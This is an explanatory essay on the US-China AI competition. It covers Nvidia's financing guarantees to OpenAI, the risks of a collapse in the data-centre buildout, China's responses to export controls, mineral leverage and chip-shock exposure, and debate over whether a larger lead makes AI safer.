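Nvidia increasingly invests in its customers and guarantees some of their payments, which helps them buy its chips. Critics call this circular. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of extra revenue before any outside customer has paid for AI. If paying customers never come, Nvidia loses both its investment and its future sales to that developer.

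All these arrangements depend on confidence because a data centre takes years to earn back its cost, and companies have to keep finding lenders for new ones in the meantime.

### The Ohio guarantee

On 26 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre in southern Ohio. The 10-gigawatt project could cost more than $500 billion including chips, according to Mint's *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $250 billion financing*. The guarantee would cover rent and debt but not chips. Nvidia was also considering financing up to $350 billion of chip purchases, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offenbar in Gesprächen über 250-Milliarden-Dollar-Bürgschaft für OpenAI*.

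Nvidia's shares fell about 5% the next day (Morningstar, *Nvidia*). The report revived fears that circular deals could spread losses through the financial system (Axios, *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, 2026).

Investors had reacted very differently in September 2025, when Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia's shares rose 4%, although the companies still had no final agreement that December, according to Fortune (2025). The guarantee was arguably riskier because Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI defaulted, probably at a time when Nvidia's own chip sales were also falling.

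Nvidia and OpenAI signed a smaller deal on 17 August that caps Nvidia's payments at $105 billion (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). The Next Web attributes the cut to the fall in Nvidia's share price. The timing fits that explanation, but neither company answered Fortune's questions. The smaller campus explains only part of the cut, because reducing the plan from 10 gigawatts to 8 would have lowered the guarantee only to $200 billion.

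Nvidia estimates that each gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, so the full campus would cost $400 billion to $480 billion. The guarantee covers about a quarter of that. OpenAI will lease the site for up to 20 years, and Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the initial phase.

The week before it signed, Nvidia and six financial institutions launched lending platforms intended to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. US regulators had made this easier in July, when their staff concluded that a rule requiring lenders to keep part of the risk did not apply to some data-centre debt. Hong notes that this lets Nvidia raise outside capital instead of carrying the risk itself. The buildout therefore depends more on outside lenders, who can stop lending.

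Nvidia has reasonable grounds for offering the guarantees. Morningstar thinks they will help Nvidia sell more equipment and encourage more people to use AI. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company was securing long-lived sites that OpenAI could upgrade with each new generation of chips. Nvidia could survive the worst case in Ohio, because $105 billion is less than two quarters of its revenue at the late-2025 rate. But this deal is one of many, and several customers could fail at the same time.

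Confidence can also fall for other reasons. Nvidia's shares dropped 10% in early trading when Huang resigned in November, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns After Affair Raises National Security Concerns*. The European Central Bank has warned that American technology shares will probably fall even if AI eventually meets investors' hopes, according to Semafor. Semafor also cites a concern that heavy borrowing by technology companies is pushing up interest rates on US government debt. OpenAI's argument requires this kind of capital scarcity, but here it raises borrowing costs for the US government rather than for Chinese companies.

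### What a collapse would leave behind

A collapse would leave the United States with a lot of cheap computing capacity. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion and its owner can't repay the loans, so the lenders sell it for $3 billion. The original investors lose most of their money, but the chips stay in the country. If the data centre earns $1 billion a year after running costs, the buyer recovers its money in three years and can afford to charge customers less than the first owner did.

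That advantage would fade as the chips aged. Buildings and power lines last much longer, so the next boom would start with some of the expensive work already done. Half-built sites would be worth less, especially those still waiting for electricity.

Little of the lost money would go to China. A fall in share prices makes investors poorer without giving them cash to invest elsewhere. Investors could still redirect some money they had not yet spent. If foreign investment in the United States fell by $60 billion and the 2025 diversion ratio of 0.10 worked in reverse, China would gain $6 billion, about 4% of Rhodium's estimate of China's AI capex in 2026. Even that is probably too high, because investors would become warier of AI everywhere. In the summer of 2026, AI shares in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also fell sharply, according to Hindustan Times.

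China could gain more if a collapse in AI investment weakened the export controls. Nvidia can tolerate losing Chinese sales while other customers buy everything it makes. If it had unsold chips and falling revenue, it would lobby harder for permission to sell to China, and officials worried about the stock market might agree. Chinese companies can also still rent computers inside the United States, and rental prices would be falling.

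### Did American spending make Beijing spend more?

The buildout would partly defeat its purpose if it led Beijing to spend more on AI. Analysts usually attribute China's push for self-reliance to export controls rather than to the buildout. Nvidia CEO Huang said in May 2025 that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. Nvidia had lobbied against the controls, so it benefits if people believe this.

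An analyst writing in American Affairs reaches a similar conclusion about chipmaking equipment. He argues that without the October 2022 controls, Chinese chip factories would have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior domestic machines, and that the controls gave local toolmakers a chance to win their business. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* (2026) also describes strong incentives for Chinese policymakers to seek a fully self-reliant chip supply.

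In response to the November 2026 rule on rented chips, Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on hardware from its own chip subsidiary, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

The evidence on Beijing's motives is less specific. Bloomberg reports that officials were drafting a 2 trillion yuan plan for a national computing network, and traces the network to the five-year plan that runs to 2030. It describes an ambition to overtake the United States and replace American technology, but doesn't say whether American spending or American controls prompted the network plan. None of these sources separates the two causes, so they cannot establish that the American buildout made Beijing spend more.

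China's spending fits a response to export controls somewhat better than an attempt to match American investment. The controls restrict chips and servers, and state investors supply a much larger share of the funding there than in AI as a whole. A government trying mainly to match American data centres would have less reason to concentrate on chips. Private companies also faced pressure from investors not to imitate the Americans. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese investors were more likely to sell a company's shares over heavy AI spending, while American investors had until recently rewarded it.

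The evidence is only suggestive, but Chinese leaders may have concluded from American spending that AI was important enough to justify the cost of self-reliance. Even so, extra money would buy China little compute while it lacks high-bandwidth memory, so higher Chinese spending in response would threaten the American lead mainly in the 2030s.

### Power and local opposition

A company with the money for chips may still have to wait for electricity. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts at the planned Ohio campus, a tenth of the total, in 2028, mostly from existing power infrastructure. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and the developer plans about 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, according to Hong. The US government controls the site's power, which Japan is funding under a trade deal, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is involved in deciding who gets it,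 according to Mint.

China has fewer problems of this kind. JPMorganChase counts China's vast energy infrastructure among the country's strengths in AI, and Beijing plans to integrate the power grid with its computing network. But electricity can't replace missing chips, so American delays narrow the gap with China only slowly. At OpenAI's figure of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, the first phase in Ohio could hold about 320,000 GPUs. Even if they were no better than the average Nvidia chip of 2026, they would provide about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, more than Huawei's whole output that year.

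Local opposition could lengthen those delays. In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 40 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, and 30 of them won more than 70% of the vote, according to Yasheng Huang in *The China Shock in the AI Era*. He also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The Democrats won the midterm elections amid the same backlash, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

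Developers can often avoid the forty measures by building elsewhere, since the country has more than 3,000 counties. But a site also needs power, which limits their options, so local bans would do the most damage where electricity is already available.

### Minerals

China can also withhold materials. It dominates rare earths and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Even a small share can matter, because a factory may have to stop if it lacks one material.

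Beijing has tightened these controls in steps since 2023. According to *Global Supply Chain Risk Assessment*, an anonymous online briefing, Beijing first restricted the metals gallium, germanium and antimony, then banned their export to the United States in December 2024. It restricted seven rare earths in April 2025. In October 2025 it added equipment and technology for processing rare earths, and for the first time claimed authority over certain goods made abroad. Beijing then suspended most of the restrictions through late 2026 under an agreement with Washington, but kept the legal powers to impose them.

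The ban of December 2024 did not visibly slow the AI boom. Nvidia's revenue reached $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025, with the ban still in force. This may be partly because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, where a ban on shipments to the United States does not stop production. Rules that cover foreign factories would be more dangerous.

Circuit boards, which servers need, are another weak point. China makes about half of the world's supply, and losing access to it would probably shut down electronics manufacturing in several American industries, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025). An export ban would also hurt China, because its manufacturers would lose sales and foreign customers would look for permanent alternatives.

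Those alternatives need buyers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States can't match China's scale alone. It recommends that the US and its allies create a market outside China large enough for their own suppliers to invest. Until they do, the threat of a ban on mineral exports gives Beijing leverage over American policy. Rhodium's later paper, *Recursive Self-Denial*, predicts that fear of retaliation will help keep Washington from fully committing to tighter chip controls. Those controls limit China's compute more than American spending does, so the threat could help China get more compute even if Beijing never imposes the ban.

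### China's exposure to a chip shock

A wider break in trade would also hurt China badly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. Its researcher Daniel Carey modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling of trade. He traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

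Such tables capture indirect dependence on chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chips make up 2% of a carmaker's costs. Another 10% goes on electronic parts, and chips account for a fifth of the cost of those parts:

**total dependence on chips = 2% + (10% × 20%) = 4%**

Counting only direct purchases would miss half of the carmaker's dependence. An economist can repeat the calculation for every industry and then estimate how much a given shortage would harm each country. China makes a large share of the world's electronics, which probably explains much of its greater exposure. In standard models of this type, factories can't quickly replace the missing input, so the estimates can be too high when companies have stockpiles or substitutes.

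Bloomberg Economics used a different model and also found that China would lose more than the United States. In its scenario of a war between the two countries over Taiwan, China's GDP falls by 11% and America's by 6.6%, according to Insurance Journal (2026), making China's loss 1.7 times as large. The two ratios aren't directly comparable because Bloomberg's war scenarios also include trade barriers and financial panic, according to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, which describes an earlier version.

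Epoch AI's figure covers whole economies, but the American AI industry may be more exposed to a Taiwan shock than China's. Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and even advanced chips made in America have to go there for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. A serious disruption would halt most of Nvidia's production, while SMIC could keep making Huawei's weaker chips in China. The United States would still have far more installed compute than China, but would add little to it. For this reason, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* says a conflict would threaten the future of American AI.

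The 2.7 ratio suggests that Beijing has strong reasons to avoid a dispute that ends in a general cut-off of chips, but it does not measure how a mineral ban would affect the United States.

### Would a larger lead make AI safer?

Some critics object to the race itself. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

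Developers who fear losing the race may release powerful systems before they know how to control them. David Sacks expressed this urgency when he said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". *China's AI runs on American chips*, the 80,000 Hours article that quotes him, argues that developers should make current systems safe before building stronger ones, even if this slows them down. Brookings makes the milder criticism that the idea of a race oversimplifies what the two countries want from AI.

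Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a secure lead makes caution possible. He expects Chinese developers to overtake American companies if those companies slow down by more than their lead, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls as especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. They fear that whoever fully automates this process first could gain a decisive advantage. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls consider recursive self-improvement a normal step in AI development. Both camps have commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

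Amodei's argument supports export controls more directly than it supports extra spending. Rhodium estimated how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese companies under two policies:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent through American cloud providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
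| Strict enforcement, with no H200 exports | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The choice of policy more than triples the compute gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly. But a larger gap adds only limited time to the lead. At the invented rate used earlier, doubling the gap adds three months.

A lead also makes AI safer only if companies use it to slow down. Anthropic's six extra weeks of safety work on each new model, for example, use up about half of a three-month lead. Qian objects that most of the pressure in Washington is against slowing down, because people who fear China treat any lead as too small to use this way.
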